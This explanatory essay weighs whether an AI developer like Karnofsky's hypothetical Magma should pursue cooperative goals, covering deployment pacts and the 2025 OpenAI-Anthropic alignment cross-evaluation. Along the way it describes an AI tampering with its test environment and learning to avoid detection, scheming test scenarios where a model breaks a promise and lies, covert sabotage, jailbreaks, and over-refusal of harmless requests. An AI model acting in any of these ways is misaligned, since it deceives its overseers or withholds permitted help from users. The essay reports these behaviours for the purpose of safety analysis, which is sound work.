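# Should a developer of transformative AI have cooperative goals?

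## What choice does a developer close to transformative AI face?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it when the foundation was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Related terms include artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence, and people use each of them differently. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* points out that even one person's preferred definition tends to be so vague that they might struggle to name the year AI passed the threshold, even after it had happened. For a company deciding what to do, the exact threshold matters less than the consequences. Once AI can do most of the work of science and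 engineering, new technologies could arrive far faster than anyone is used to, and the people in charge of the AI could have unusual influence over what happens next.

A developer, meaning a company that trains AI systems at this frontier, has to think about alignment and deployment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people would want it to pursue if they could follow everything it was doing. Deployment means putting the system to use, which involves deciding when to do it, for what purposes, and how to deal with others who are building similar systems. Karnofsky, in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), treated deployment as a problem in its own right. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let a less careful developer cause one.

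### The Magma scenario

A few months earlier, Karnofsky (2022) had described a concrete version of the problem in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* His method, which he calls nearcasting, is to ask what people should do if the key events happened in a world much like the present one. He imagines a company called Magma, a name he took from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma would use what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, in which people approve or disapprove of the model's behavior on many kinds of work and training pushes the model towards whatever wins approval.

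Karnofsky also assumes that Magma can spend more than six months, but less than two years, on extra safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system. Magma could have this time because of its own advantages in money, algorithms and talent, or because its rivals are about as cautious as it is and would not rush out a system just because Magma had paused. So even in the original scenario, the time available depends partly on how other companies behave.

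Magma faces two opposing risks. The first, action risk, is that Magma causes a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system of its own. This could happen even if Magma only wants to make money or cure cancer, because its training method rewards whatever looks good to a supervisor. For example, an AI that writes code could tamper with the environment its code runs in to make the program seem to perform better than it does. Training reinforces the tampering if the supervisor misses it. If the supervisor penalises it, the model may learn either to stop tampering or to avoid getting caught. Good conduct in testing is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has real opportunities to take control of resources. Karnofsky thinks free access to the internet might be enough of an opportunity for a sufficiently capable system.

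Magma runs an inaction risk if it holds back. If its leaders decide never to build anything so dangerous, somebody else may build it anyway, and a company willing to deploy when Magma would not is probably less careful.

Opinions differ widely on how bad Magma's position is. In a reply to Karnofsky, Eli Lifland estimated a 25% chance that Magma would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. His co-author, Charlotte Siegmann, estimated 56%. Both acknowledged that their numbers were uncertain, and Lifland thought a few months of full-time work on the question could move his to anywhere between 10% and 50%.

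Let A be the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe once deployed, and B the chance that a rival's system causes one before Magma deploys. If we generously assume that a safe deployment by Magma ends the danger from everyone else, the total risk is B + (1 − B) × A. Waiting lowers A by leaving time for alignment work, but it raises B.

Some invented numbers:

| Magma deploys | A | B | Total risk |
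|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| After six months | 20% | 2% | about 22% |
| After a year | 15% | 10% | about 24% |
| After a year, if rivals also hold back | 15% | 3% | about 18% |

Magma does best to deploy at around six months if its rivals are moving at full speed, but the longer wait is better if they hold back too. A developer that takes B as given will look for the best time to deploy, while one that thinks it can lower B has other options. Much of the argument about Magma's goals depends on how far it can lower B and by what means. Neither number is easy to measure, and a company in Magma's position has a strong incentive to believe that its own system is the safe one.

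### Caution and competition

Karnofsky described two ways of looking at such a situation, the "caution" frame and the "competition" frame, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes.

The caution frame is about how and when people build transformative AI. Karnofsky ranked the ways the transition might go. The worst is misaligned AI, where systems with their own objectives push humanity aside or wipe it out. Next is what he called adversarial technological maturity, in which the AI does what its owners want, but countries and coalitions use it to outrun or attack one another, and the result could be war or the permanent rule of a single person. It would be better if governments negotiated limits in advance. The best outcome would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people worked out together what sort of future they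 wanted. If this ranking is right, haste is the main danger, and it makes sense to build trust between the major powers, fund alignment research, and press developers to consider the consequences before they publish a result or scale it up.

The competition frame is about who develops transformative AI first. The government of the country where it appears could make most of the crucial decisions about it, and so could the people running the company that built it. Somebody who thinks this way asks which governments are authoritarian and which executives are wise, then tries to speed up the side they prefer. This can directly contradict the practical advice of the caution frame, in which faster progress is often harmful even at a well-run company.

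Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition, for reasons that have more to do with psychology than with AI. People find it more stirring to help the good side beat the bad side than to help everybody avoid an impersonal disaster caused by sloppy design. They are also too confident about which side is the good one. Competing tends to be more lucrative and exciting than restraint, since it often means building up a company or a national industry. And people easily fear falling behind a frightening rival, while misaligned AI sounds to many of them like science fiction.

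These points give a reason to distrust enthusiasm for racing, particularly from people who profit from it. They don't show that the competition frame is mistaken, and Karnofsky did not claim they did. He put serious weight on both frames and said he was quite uncertain which mattered more.

Karnofsky's main open question was how hard alignment will turn out to be. If it is easy, advanced AI will probably serve whoever builds it, so the builder's identity matters a great deal. It matters little who the builder is if alignment is very hard, because a rushed system may serve nobody. Expert opinion did little to settle the question. In an informal survey he cited, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%.

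Even someone who worries only about misalignment might want one careful country to hurry, so that it gains a lead long enough to slow down later and do the safety work properly. Magma's lead of six months to two years is an example. A developer can therefore hold all the beliefs of the caution frame and behave much like a competitor until the last year or so.

### Two plans for Magma

Karnofsky gives Magma the top-level goal of reducing the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe, while avoiding causing one itself. He outlines three steps: Magma aligns its AI, prevents others from deploying misaligned systems or defends against those already at large, and deploys its own AI, which may be a large part of the defence.

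Aligned systems could help defend against misaligned ones by finding and patching the security holes they would exploit. They could also help companies and governments watch for signs of dangerous activity, or take up the economic opportunities that a misaligned system would need to gain money and influence. They could do alignment research, which Magma could share with its competitors. The most forceful option would be for Magma to lend its AI to a government or an international body to detect and stop dangerous projects, including by military means. Karnofsky concedes that this last category "brings many concerns of its own".

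Lifland and Siegmann argued that taking the caution frame seriously might change the plan itself:

| | Karnofsky's plan | Lifland and Siegmann's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Magma's own AI | Align it | Align it and test how well aligned it is |
| Misaligned AI built by others | Prevent its deployment or defend against it, probably using Magma's AI | Stop it, probably using Magma's AI |
| Other cautious developers | No separate step | Help them to align their systems |
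| Deployment | Magma deploys its own AI | Leading developers agree to deploy the most aligned system, whoever built it, so Magma may keep back a fairly well-aligned system of its own |
| Test results | No separate step | Possible evidence for persuading policymakers to regulate developers strictly |

The two columns differ less than they seem to. Karnofsky already suggests sharing alignment methods with competitors and using evidence of misalignment to argue for slowing all AI development. Lifland and Siegmann doubted that he would disagree with them, and presented their version as an extension of his.

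The agreement on deployment, or deployment pact, is the main addition to Karnofsky's three steps, which end with Magma deploying its AI. Under the pact, Magma could do everything well and still not deploy its system because another company's turned out to be safer. The argument for accepting this is that alignment is partly a matter of luck, so the developer who spends most on safety will not always end up with the safest system. Lifland and Siegmann also expected prestige to be an obstacle. They thought any executive would find it hard to resist deploying the most powerful technology in history, and that it might help if holding back a potentially dangerous model carried some prestige too.

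They called the alternative probably better "if feasible", but cautioned that it might not be feasible if it made several incautious actors much more likely to speed up. This could happen because, once the most careful developers have agreed to wait for one another, companies outside the agreement and their investors know they have more time to get ahead than they had thought. The pact is supposed to lower B in the arithmetic above, but B comes mostly from the people least likely to sign. If they accelerate, Magma ends up waiting longer while the danger from outside grows faster.

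Time is another difficulty. Lifland and Siegmann guessed, very roughly, that helping rivals with alignment and writing the agreements would take one to 36 months, even in the most favourable 0.5% to 10% of scenarios. Magma's lead is six to 24 months, so at the slow end of the estimate the agreement would come into force after the lead had gone. This suggests that a developer interested in the cooperative plan should start negotiating well before transformative AI is a year away.

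### The position in late 2026

Real developers in late 2026 are building something like what Magma builds, but they seem to have less of a lead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, and the company still describes humans as central to the work. Anthropic claims that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Outsiders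 can only partly check such figures. The evaluation organisation METR had high access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. That precaution makes most sense if other developers are close enough to use the information, and several do appear to be within months of each other. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin spoke of perhaps five top players. Karnofsky had by then joined one of them, Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Lifland and Siegmann had questioned whether Magma's window was realistic. They suggested that developers might manage to cooperate if the window were longer than two years,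 but would want to compete and would spy on one another if it were shorter than six months. The gaps between developers in late 2026 look closer to the shorter window.

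## What makes a goal cooperative rather than unilateral?

A goal is cooperative if other affected actors could accept its success and if it doesn't depend on the developer winning. A developer with a unilateral goal sets that goal for itself and pursues it through its own lead, without needing the consent of others. Suppose a rival finishes before Magma, with a system at least as safe as Magma's, and uses it in ways that most people can live with. Magma's leaders might be disappointed, but if their goal was cooperative, they have got what they wanted.

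Many plans fall between the two definitions, which are not exact opposites. People may call a developer cooperative because of the outcome it wants, because it does not mind who gets there first, because it asks permission, or because it avoids force. A developer can be cooperative in one of these respects and unilateral in another.

### Four respects in which a developer can cooperate

The outcome includes both who benefits and whose values count. A developer might pay everyone on Earth a generous income and still decide by itself what its AI will teach children, or which political movements it will help. Everyone would benefit, but only the developer's values would have shaped the result. (Giving weight to several parties' values within one AI is a technical problem as well as a political one.)

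A later post on Cold Takes reduces the competition frame to the question "will the right or the wrong people build powerful AI first?" A developer with a cooperative goal can still ask this, because some rivals may be reckless or want power over everybody else, but it can't assume that its own staff are the right people. One way to check for that assumption is to write the goal without names, as a description of the safety work and commitments the winner ought to have, and ask whether the developer's leaders would still be content if a rival fitted it better. In its charter, OpenAI conditionally promises to stop competing with such a rival and assist it.

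In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) used a related test. They wanted policy advice that people with very different politics could all use if AI came to surpass human abilities across the board, and they left out any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If A and B each have extra reason to harm the other, both may be inclined to attack, but neither wants "attack each other more" as a general policy. "Make sure that we win" fails in much the same way. If five developers adopt it, at least four will lose, and their efforts speed up the race for everyone. But all five could succeed at "make sure that nobody deploys a catastrophic system".

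Whether a goal is cooperative also depends on who authorises the decision, which could be the company's board, its government, several governments or a wider public. Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for letting people take part in political decisions: they bring information, their interests are more likely to be considered, and taking part may be valuable in itself. Very capable AI might weaken the first two reasons, because it could have more information than voters do and might predict their preferences without asking. A developer could therefore claim that it doesn't need to consult anyone because its AI can already predict what people want. But people would have only the developer's word that those predictions were correct.

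The last difference is whether the goal is achieved by consent or by force. Consent is normally enough to make a deal legitimate, but Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person agreeing had a qualified AI adviser of their own. A developer that won the world over with such a system would have used no force, but it would be odd to call the result cooperative.

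The outcome and the indifference to who wins are part of the goal itself. Authorisation and means describe how the developer pursues it, but they still affect whether the goal is cooperative, because people may reject a good outcome because of how it came about.

### Hard cases

| Case | Outcome | Who gets there first | Authorisation | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer races alone but means to share all the benefits | Generous, if it keeps its word | It wants to win | Its own leaders | No force, but it exposes everyone to risk |
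| Developers cooperate against the public interest | Good for the group | Any member will do | One another | Consent within the group |
| A developer sides with its own government against a rival state | Depends on what the rival's people get | Its own side must win | One government | Possibly force |
| Governments authorise a forced shutdown of rivals | Possibly good for everyone | Any developer that meets the rule | One or more governments | Force |

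A developer that races alone may intend a generous outcome, but it has little else in its favour. Bostrom and colleagues argue that it ought to share the benefits because everyone bears the risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Since the development of AI endangers her, fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit if things go well. But a share of the benefit compensates her only if she survives, and nobody asked her whether she accepted the risk. She also has to rely on the developer to keep its promise when it may have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

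Bostrom and colleagues note that a generous future could come about because many actors with different values each keep some influence, or because a single extremely powerful actor turns out to be generous. Suppose each holder of power has a 20% chance of being completely ungenerous. If a single developer controls everything, there is a 20% chance that everybody else gets nothing. If five independent actors share control, the chance that all of them are ungenerous is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. The actual gap would be smaller, because real companies and governments are not independent of one another and five powers might fight, but it still gives outsiders a reason to prefer an arrangement that doesn't depend on a single developer's promise.

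This developer's goal is unilateral unless it would be just as happy to see a rival with the same commitment to share win. If it would, racing is a tactic toward a cooperative goal, and people can debate whether the tactic is good.

Developers may cooperate with each other in ways that harm everyone else. They could keep quiet about accidents, oppose a liability law, or agree on a safety standard low enough to suit them all. The public is affected and has accepted none of this, so the goal fails the definition however friendly the developers are. Developers may also cause this kind of harm without an agreement. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which a company rushes out software for robots such as drones, with explanations of its behaviour meant more to reassure than to clarify. Regulators lack the expertise to notice,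 and other companies do much the same until there is a catastrophe.

In the same article, OpenAI holds that developers cooperate by taking proper safety precautions, not by ceasing to compete. This would rule out price-fixing, but it is less help with a deployment pact, under which developers would stop competing over their most important decision. It would be hard to tell such a pact from a cartel by reading its terms. An outsider would need to know who tests the systems, whether the results are public, and whether anyone outside the group can object. OpenAI also mentions the American nuclear industry, which created and paid for a private regulator after the Three Mile Island accident. The regulator evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. One company's accident can damage public trust in all of them, which gives them a reason both to prevent accidents and to hide the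 ones that happen.

Siding with one's own government is harder to judge. The main argument for it comes from the competition frame. Cold Takes notes that some governments are more likely than others to use AI to entrench one group's power. If a rival state would use its victory to make its rule permanent, its rulers' objections should probably count for less than the interests of the people they rule, who are also affected actors under the definition. However, Karnofsky wrote that there was no government he felt great about in this respect. Officials in the rival state can also make the same argument against one's own government, which puts both sides in the position of A and B above.

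A developer could take its government's side in a less one-sided way by helping it stay ahead so that it has something to bargain with. The government would then offer the rival a share of the benefits, security guarantees and mutual inspection. The goal is a settlement the rival could accept, though the developer wants its own side to negotiate from strength. But the rival can't easily tell this goal from a one-sided one while the race is on, and may respond with sabotage or threats before any offer arrives.

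A forced shutdown uses the least cooperative means of the four, but it may be better authorised than the others. Karnofsky would reserve this, the most forceful of his options, for cases where nothing else could prevent dangerous deployments. Governments might then act on the advice of an international agency. Bostrom and colleagues likewise want somebody to be able to take drastic steps in time if a catastrophe would otherwise follow, but leave open whether this should be one actor or several.

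Force of this kind can serve a cooperative goal, much as the police can enforce a law that most people accept. A lot depends on whether the rule also binds Magma. If every developer above a certain level of capability has to stop or pass the same tests, a company that has to close loses nothing that its rivals keep. If Magma supplies the evidence against its rivals and the AI that shuts them down, and then deploys alone, the government's approval does little to make the goal cooperative. It also matters which governments have agreed, because one government's permission means little to a company in another country or to that country's army.

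If Magma acted on its own authority, it would be attempting what people in the field call a pivotal act, a single action with powerful AI that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Karnofsky was wary of the developer's judgement in a closely related decision, whether to deploy a risky system before somebody else deploys a worse one. He thought the bar for deploying should be high, because any actor is naturally biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

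### Karnofsky's modest end state

Karnofsky gave Magma a deliberately limited aim. Advanced technology should be safe and widely available, and the world's political arrangements should by default stay roughly as they are, with the same governments in charge of the same populations. Improving those arrangements would be up to the world as a whole, not Magma or its AI. He chose this aim because he hoped many parties could accept it, though he didn't present it as anyone's ideal.

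Many people could probably accept a goal under which governments keep their powers and no AI company becomes a government. Bostrom and colleagues arrive at a similar aim, which they call continuity. They worry that advanced AI could concentrate wealth and power in very few hands, or reshuffle them so thoroughly that a person's position today would be a poor guide to their position afterwards. Anyone who expects to lose in the reshuffle has a reason to want continuity, as does anyone who needs existing institutions to last long enough to make new agreements.

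People living under a dictatorship might reasonably refuse an end state that leaves the dictator in place, and AI could make their position worse. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, automated security and surveillance would make it easier for a regime to survive without the support of the wider elite or the public. A ruler who now has to keep soldiers and workers reasonably content might no longer need to.

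The balance between countries could change too, since the country where transformative AI appears could become many times richer than its neighbours even if no borders changed. "Widely available" is also vague. Karnofsky suggested that some products might go only to states that comply with a wider regulatory regime, for example by letting an agency monitor their AI projects, and that developers might train AI to refuse some legal but dangerous requests. Someone would have to decide which states comply and which requests are dangerous.

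Karnofsky was also willing to depart from neutrality. If several actors were credibly trying to dominate the world permanently, he thought a company like Magma might help a beneficial coalition prevail. Even in a calmer world, he wanted frontier companies to try to give an advantage to governments that are relatively positive forces. A government that doubts Magma would include it in that group has less reason to accept the plan.

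The modest end state works best as a truce. It would let people put off some of the questions most likely to divide them. Cold Takes gives the example of how many digital people (people who exist as software) each country may create, and in which region of space. The truce would fail if somebody used the time to build a lead so large that they no longer had to negotiate.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

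People can agree more easily when none of them wants everything. Bostrom and colleagues describe "resource-satiable" values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, at a cost of 5% of the world's output. For 7.6 billion people, this comes to about $304 trillion a year, so total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one measures it. That is roughly six doublings, which would take about two centuries if output per person kept doubling about every 35 years, as it has over the past century. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once emulations of human brains can do the work.

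In a world so rich that 0.1% of one state's output could give everybody on Earth an excellent life, it would matter enormously that the state gave 0.1% rather than nothing, but it might hardly matter whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this reliable minimum of generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

This changes what outsiders should want from a developer. Suppose one developer has an even chance of giving away 20% of its gains or nothing at all, and another is certain to give 1%. The first gives ten times as much on average, but if 1% is enough for everyone to live well, the second is a much better bet.

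Easily satisfied goals also make it easier for rivals to reach a deal. In an example with invented numbers, two developers can either divide the future's resources between them or race to take them all. A race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the winner takes everything, and each developer optimistically believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each developer's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources until it has all it wants.

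| | Each wants as much as possible | Each is fully satisfied with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction from racing | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |
| Smallest share each would accept instead | 56% of all resources | 2.8% of all resources |
| Total needed for a deal | 112% | 5.6% |

The developers who want as much as possible can't reach a deal because together they demand more than there is, even though both know that the race may end in catastrophe. If each realistically put its chances at 50%, each would accept 40% and they could settle. The developers with modest wants can settle even when they are overconfident, which is a considerable advantage because people who run AI companies are likely to be overconfident.

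Abundance doesn't help with every disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values that face little direct opposition and compete with others only for resources. They describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor, because it makes meat cheaper, and discourages it once the country is rich enough. Good meat substitutes could remove the conflict. But no amount of wealth will satisfy both a movement that wants its religion to govern everyone and the neighbours who refuse to live under it. Military security can present the same problem when two states each want to be stronger than the other.

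Personal power may be easier to share. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They add that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, so most actors would gain from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, as they would from insurance. But the leaders of AI companies may not have typical attitudes to power, and a developer will see less need for such an agreement the further it pulls ahead.

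### Cooperation as a tactic

We can infer rather little about a developer's goals if we know only that it is racing, or only that it has signed an agreement. A developer that wants everything for itself may sign an agreement because it is useful for the time being, and one with a cooperative goal may race. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should "care a lot about winning the race", but said in the same interview that it would be ideal if the world moved a lot more slowly. He sees a place at the frontier as a way to reduce risk, for instance by developing safety measures cheap enough for other companies to adopt.

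Often it doesn't matter whether a party's goals are cooperative. As OpenAI observes, makers of USB connectors keep to the standard because a connector that doesn't won't work with most devices, and nobody needs to ask what they want for humanity. OpenAI lists several conditions that make cooperation worthwhile: each party trusts the others to do their part, all of them gain a lot from success and lose a lot from failure, and nobody gains much by cheating or suffers much if somebody else cheats. Transformative AI could upset the conditions about cheating, because a developer that cheats near the end might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the others might never get a chance to respond.

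Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 a year to each developer, and that breaking it is worth 30 at any time. With five years to go, keeping the agreement is worth 50, so self-interest is enough to sustain it. With two years to go, keeping it is worth only 20, so a developer that cooperates only for tactical reasons will break it. The other developers can work this out too, and if they expect a betrayal in the last two years, they have a reason to break the agreement before then. It could therefore collapse much earlier than anyone's immediate interests would suggest. A developer that wants the shared outcome for its own sake will see less to gain from cheating, because it counts damage to that outcome as its own loss.

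Rivals can't directly see whether a developer's goal is cooperative, and its behavior is often ambiguous. For example, a developer that has fallen behind has a selfish reason to propose that everybody slow down and share. The same proposal is better evidence of a cooperative goal if it comes from the leader, particularly if the leader gives up something it could not easily get back. Even then, rivals may wonder how long the goal will last, since the people who hold it may leave or lose control of the company, and their successors may want to win.

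## How much is gained by deploying the most aligned system, whoever built it?

Before signing a deployment pact, Magma's leaders would want to know how often a rival's system is likely to be better aligned than their own, and by how much.

Lifland and Siegmann argue from the premise that alignment comes in degrees. For example, an AI might never be honest, be honest only when its user wants it to be, or be honest almost always, even when a user asks for fake news. An AI whose honesty people could verify would be better still. A developer should therefore want the most aligned system available, even if a less aligned one would avoid disaster.

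The other part of the argument is luck, since a developer has to bet on an approach to alignment before anyone knows which approaches work. Lifland and Siegmann imagine that firm 1 has a 10% chance of building a fully aligned AI and firm 2 has a 4% chance. They suggest that if firm 1 tests its finished system, more than half the time it will lower its estimate that the system is fully aligned to less than 4%, and will then prefer to let firm 2 deploy instead.

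They don't describe such a test, but it needn't be very good. Suppose it passes every aligned system and catches 60% of misaligned ones. Firm 1's system then fails 54% of the time, and each time firm 1 does better to let firm 2 deploy instead. The chance that somebody deploys an aligned system rises from 10% to about 12%. Perfect tests of both systems would raise it to 13.6%, if the two firms' chances are independent. In the remaining 86% of cases neither system is aligned, and picking the better one doesn't help much. A pact therefore needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking, so that members deploy nothing if no system is good enough.

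### The toy model

Lifland and Siegmann also give a model in which alignment is a matter of degree. They call it oversimplified, but it helps show what the argument depends on. Each firm's alignment is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of a central value n, which represents the resources the firm puts into alignment. For firm 1, n is 1, so its alignment falls between 0.5 and 1.5. For firm 2, n is 0.75, so the range is 0.25 to 1.25. The value of the future is the square of the alignment of whichever AI plays the pivotal role, so each equal improvement in alignment is worth more than the last.

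If a number is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance w of n, the average of its square is n² + w²/3. Before any tests, this gives:

- Firm 1: 1² + 0.5²/3 = 1.083
- Firm 2: 0.75² + 0.5²/3 = 0.646

Firm 1 now tests its system, and the test halves its uncertainty. If the new central estimate is t, the true alignment is within 0.25 of t and the expected value is t² + 0.25²/3, or t² + 0.021. Firm 1 prefers firm 2's untested system if this is less than 0.646. That happens when t is below the square root of 0.625, which is about 0.791. Since t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance is about 29%. (Lifland and Siegmann print 0.798 and 30%, a small slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

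A more serious problem is that the test contradicts the model's starting assumptions. If t comes out at 0.5, firm 1 is supposed to believe that its alignment is between 0.25 and 0.75, although it had already ruled out anything below 0.5. The same thing happens at the top of the range. As a result, testing firm 1's system raises its average expected value from 1.083 to 1.104 before anyone has acted on the results, which can't be right because measuring a system doesn't make it better on average.

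The model is easy to fix, though the calculations from here on are not Lifland and Siegmann's. If a test always leaves firm 1 with an evenly spread range half as wide as before, it must show whether the system's value is in the upper or lower half of the original range. In the lower half, firm 1's system is worth 0.583 on average, which is less than firm 2's 0.646. Firm 1 should therefore defer to firm 2 half the time, much more often than in the original model. But firm 1 gains only about 3% by deferring, because firm 2's untested system is only slightly better in those cases.

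The gain is larger if both systems can be tested perfectly. Firm 2's system is better 28% of the time, since firm 2 has to be luckier than firm 1 by more than 0.25. Deploying whichever system is better raises the expected value from 1.083 to 1.206, a gain of 11%.

This gain is sensitive to the assumptions. In each row here, the tests are perfect and the comparison is with always deploying firm 1's system:

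| Version of the model | Chance that another firm's system is better | Gain from deploying the best |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 28% | 11% |
| Firm 2 has half of firm 1's resources (n = 0.5) | 12.5% | 3% |
| The two firms are equal (n = 1) | 50% | 31% |
| Five equal firms | 80% | 66% |
| Value rises in proportion to alignment, not its square | 28% | 7% |
| The two firms have the same luck half the time | 14% | 6% |
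| The two firms always have the same luck | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages mean little, because nobody knows how to measure alignment or the value of the future on such a scale. But a pact helps most when several developers are about equally good at alignment and their successes and failures are independent, while a developer far ahead of the others in safety gains little from it.

The gain also depends on who would deploy without a pact. The table assumes firm 1 would, but in a race it may be whichever firm finishes first. If each firm in the original pair is equally likely to finish first, the expected value without a pact is only 0.865, and the gain from deploying the better system is 40%.

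But a pact with a bad judge can do harm. If the judge is equally likely to pick the worse system however far apart the two systems are, the gain for the original pair of firms disappears once the judge is wrong 18% of the time. Above that rate, it would be better to trust the firm with the stronger safety programme and skip the comparison. Mistakes would do less harm if they happened mainly when the systems were close. If the firms start out equal, any judge that does better than a coin toss is an improvement.

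### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran something like the comparison a pact would need. Each company ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and relaxed some safety filters around its own models so that the other's tests could work. They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). They exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

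*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, which was a version of Claude. The auditor made up situations, played the user in long conversations, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

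OpenAI (2025) tested, among other things, whether the models would give away a secret password or invent facts about real people. It also ran 13 scenarios designed to provoke scheming, each 100 times per model. In one scenario, the AI can access a powerful tool only by promising not to use a certain function, and then finds that using that function would lead to a much better result. OpenAI recorded whether the AI broke its promise and whether it lied about this afterwards.

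Bowman and colleagues found no egregiously misaligned model from either company, but no model came out best on everything:

| Behaviour | Tested by | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with clearly harmful requests | Anthropic | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 (under 1% of conversations) | o3 (about 4%) |
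| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user argues against them | OpenAI | Both Claude models | OpenAI's models, though o3 was close |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round safety training | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | Both Claude models |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on |

Neither company claimed that its comparison was precise. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only set-up it had built for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The Claude models also looked much better at secretly sabotaging a task, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this to differences in how well the models could work with Anthropic's tools. OpenAI had built many of its tests around the known weaknesses of its own models, so they may have missed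 other weaknesses in Claude.

Even within Anthropic's report, the results differ between sections. The summary rates o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but the section on the automated auditor lists it among the models that were worse on many measures. o3 did very well with that auditor, but with a second one, which chose its own lines of attack, it was no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. If two auditors from one company can produce different results for the same model, several competing companies will find it even harder to agree on a ranking.

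The two companies haven't done this regularly. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use might work better on a large scale. Shortly after the exercise, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of misaligned behaviour on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. This comparison covered more developers, but Anthropic chose all the tests.

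In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to a second exchange. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models on condition that it kept no data. Mint describes the negotiations as ongoing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand account that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

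Even if they had signed it, the agreement would have been of limited use for a deployment pact, which has to compare systems before release. Elon Musk proposed something closer to this in the same month. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release, but he said his rivals had not accepted.

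### Can anyone say which system is most aligned?

The toy model gives each system a single number, but real systems have many good and bad qualities, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. For example, when OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions, so it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Further testing won't settle which is more aligned, because some people prefer an assistant that admits it doesn't know, while others would accept some mistakes to get more answers.

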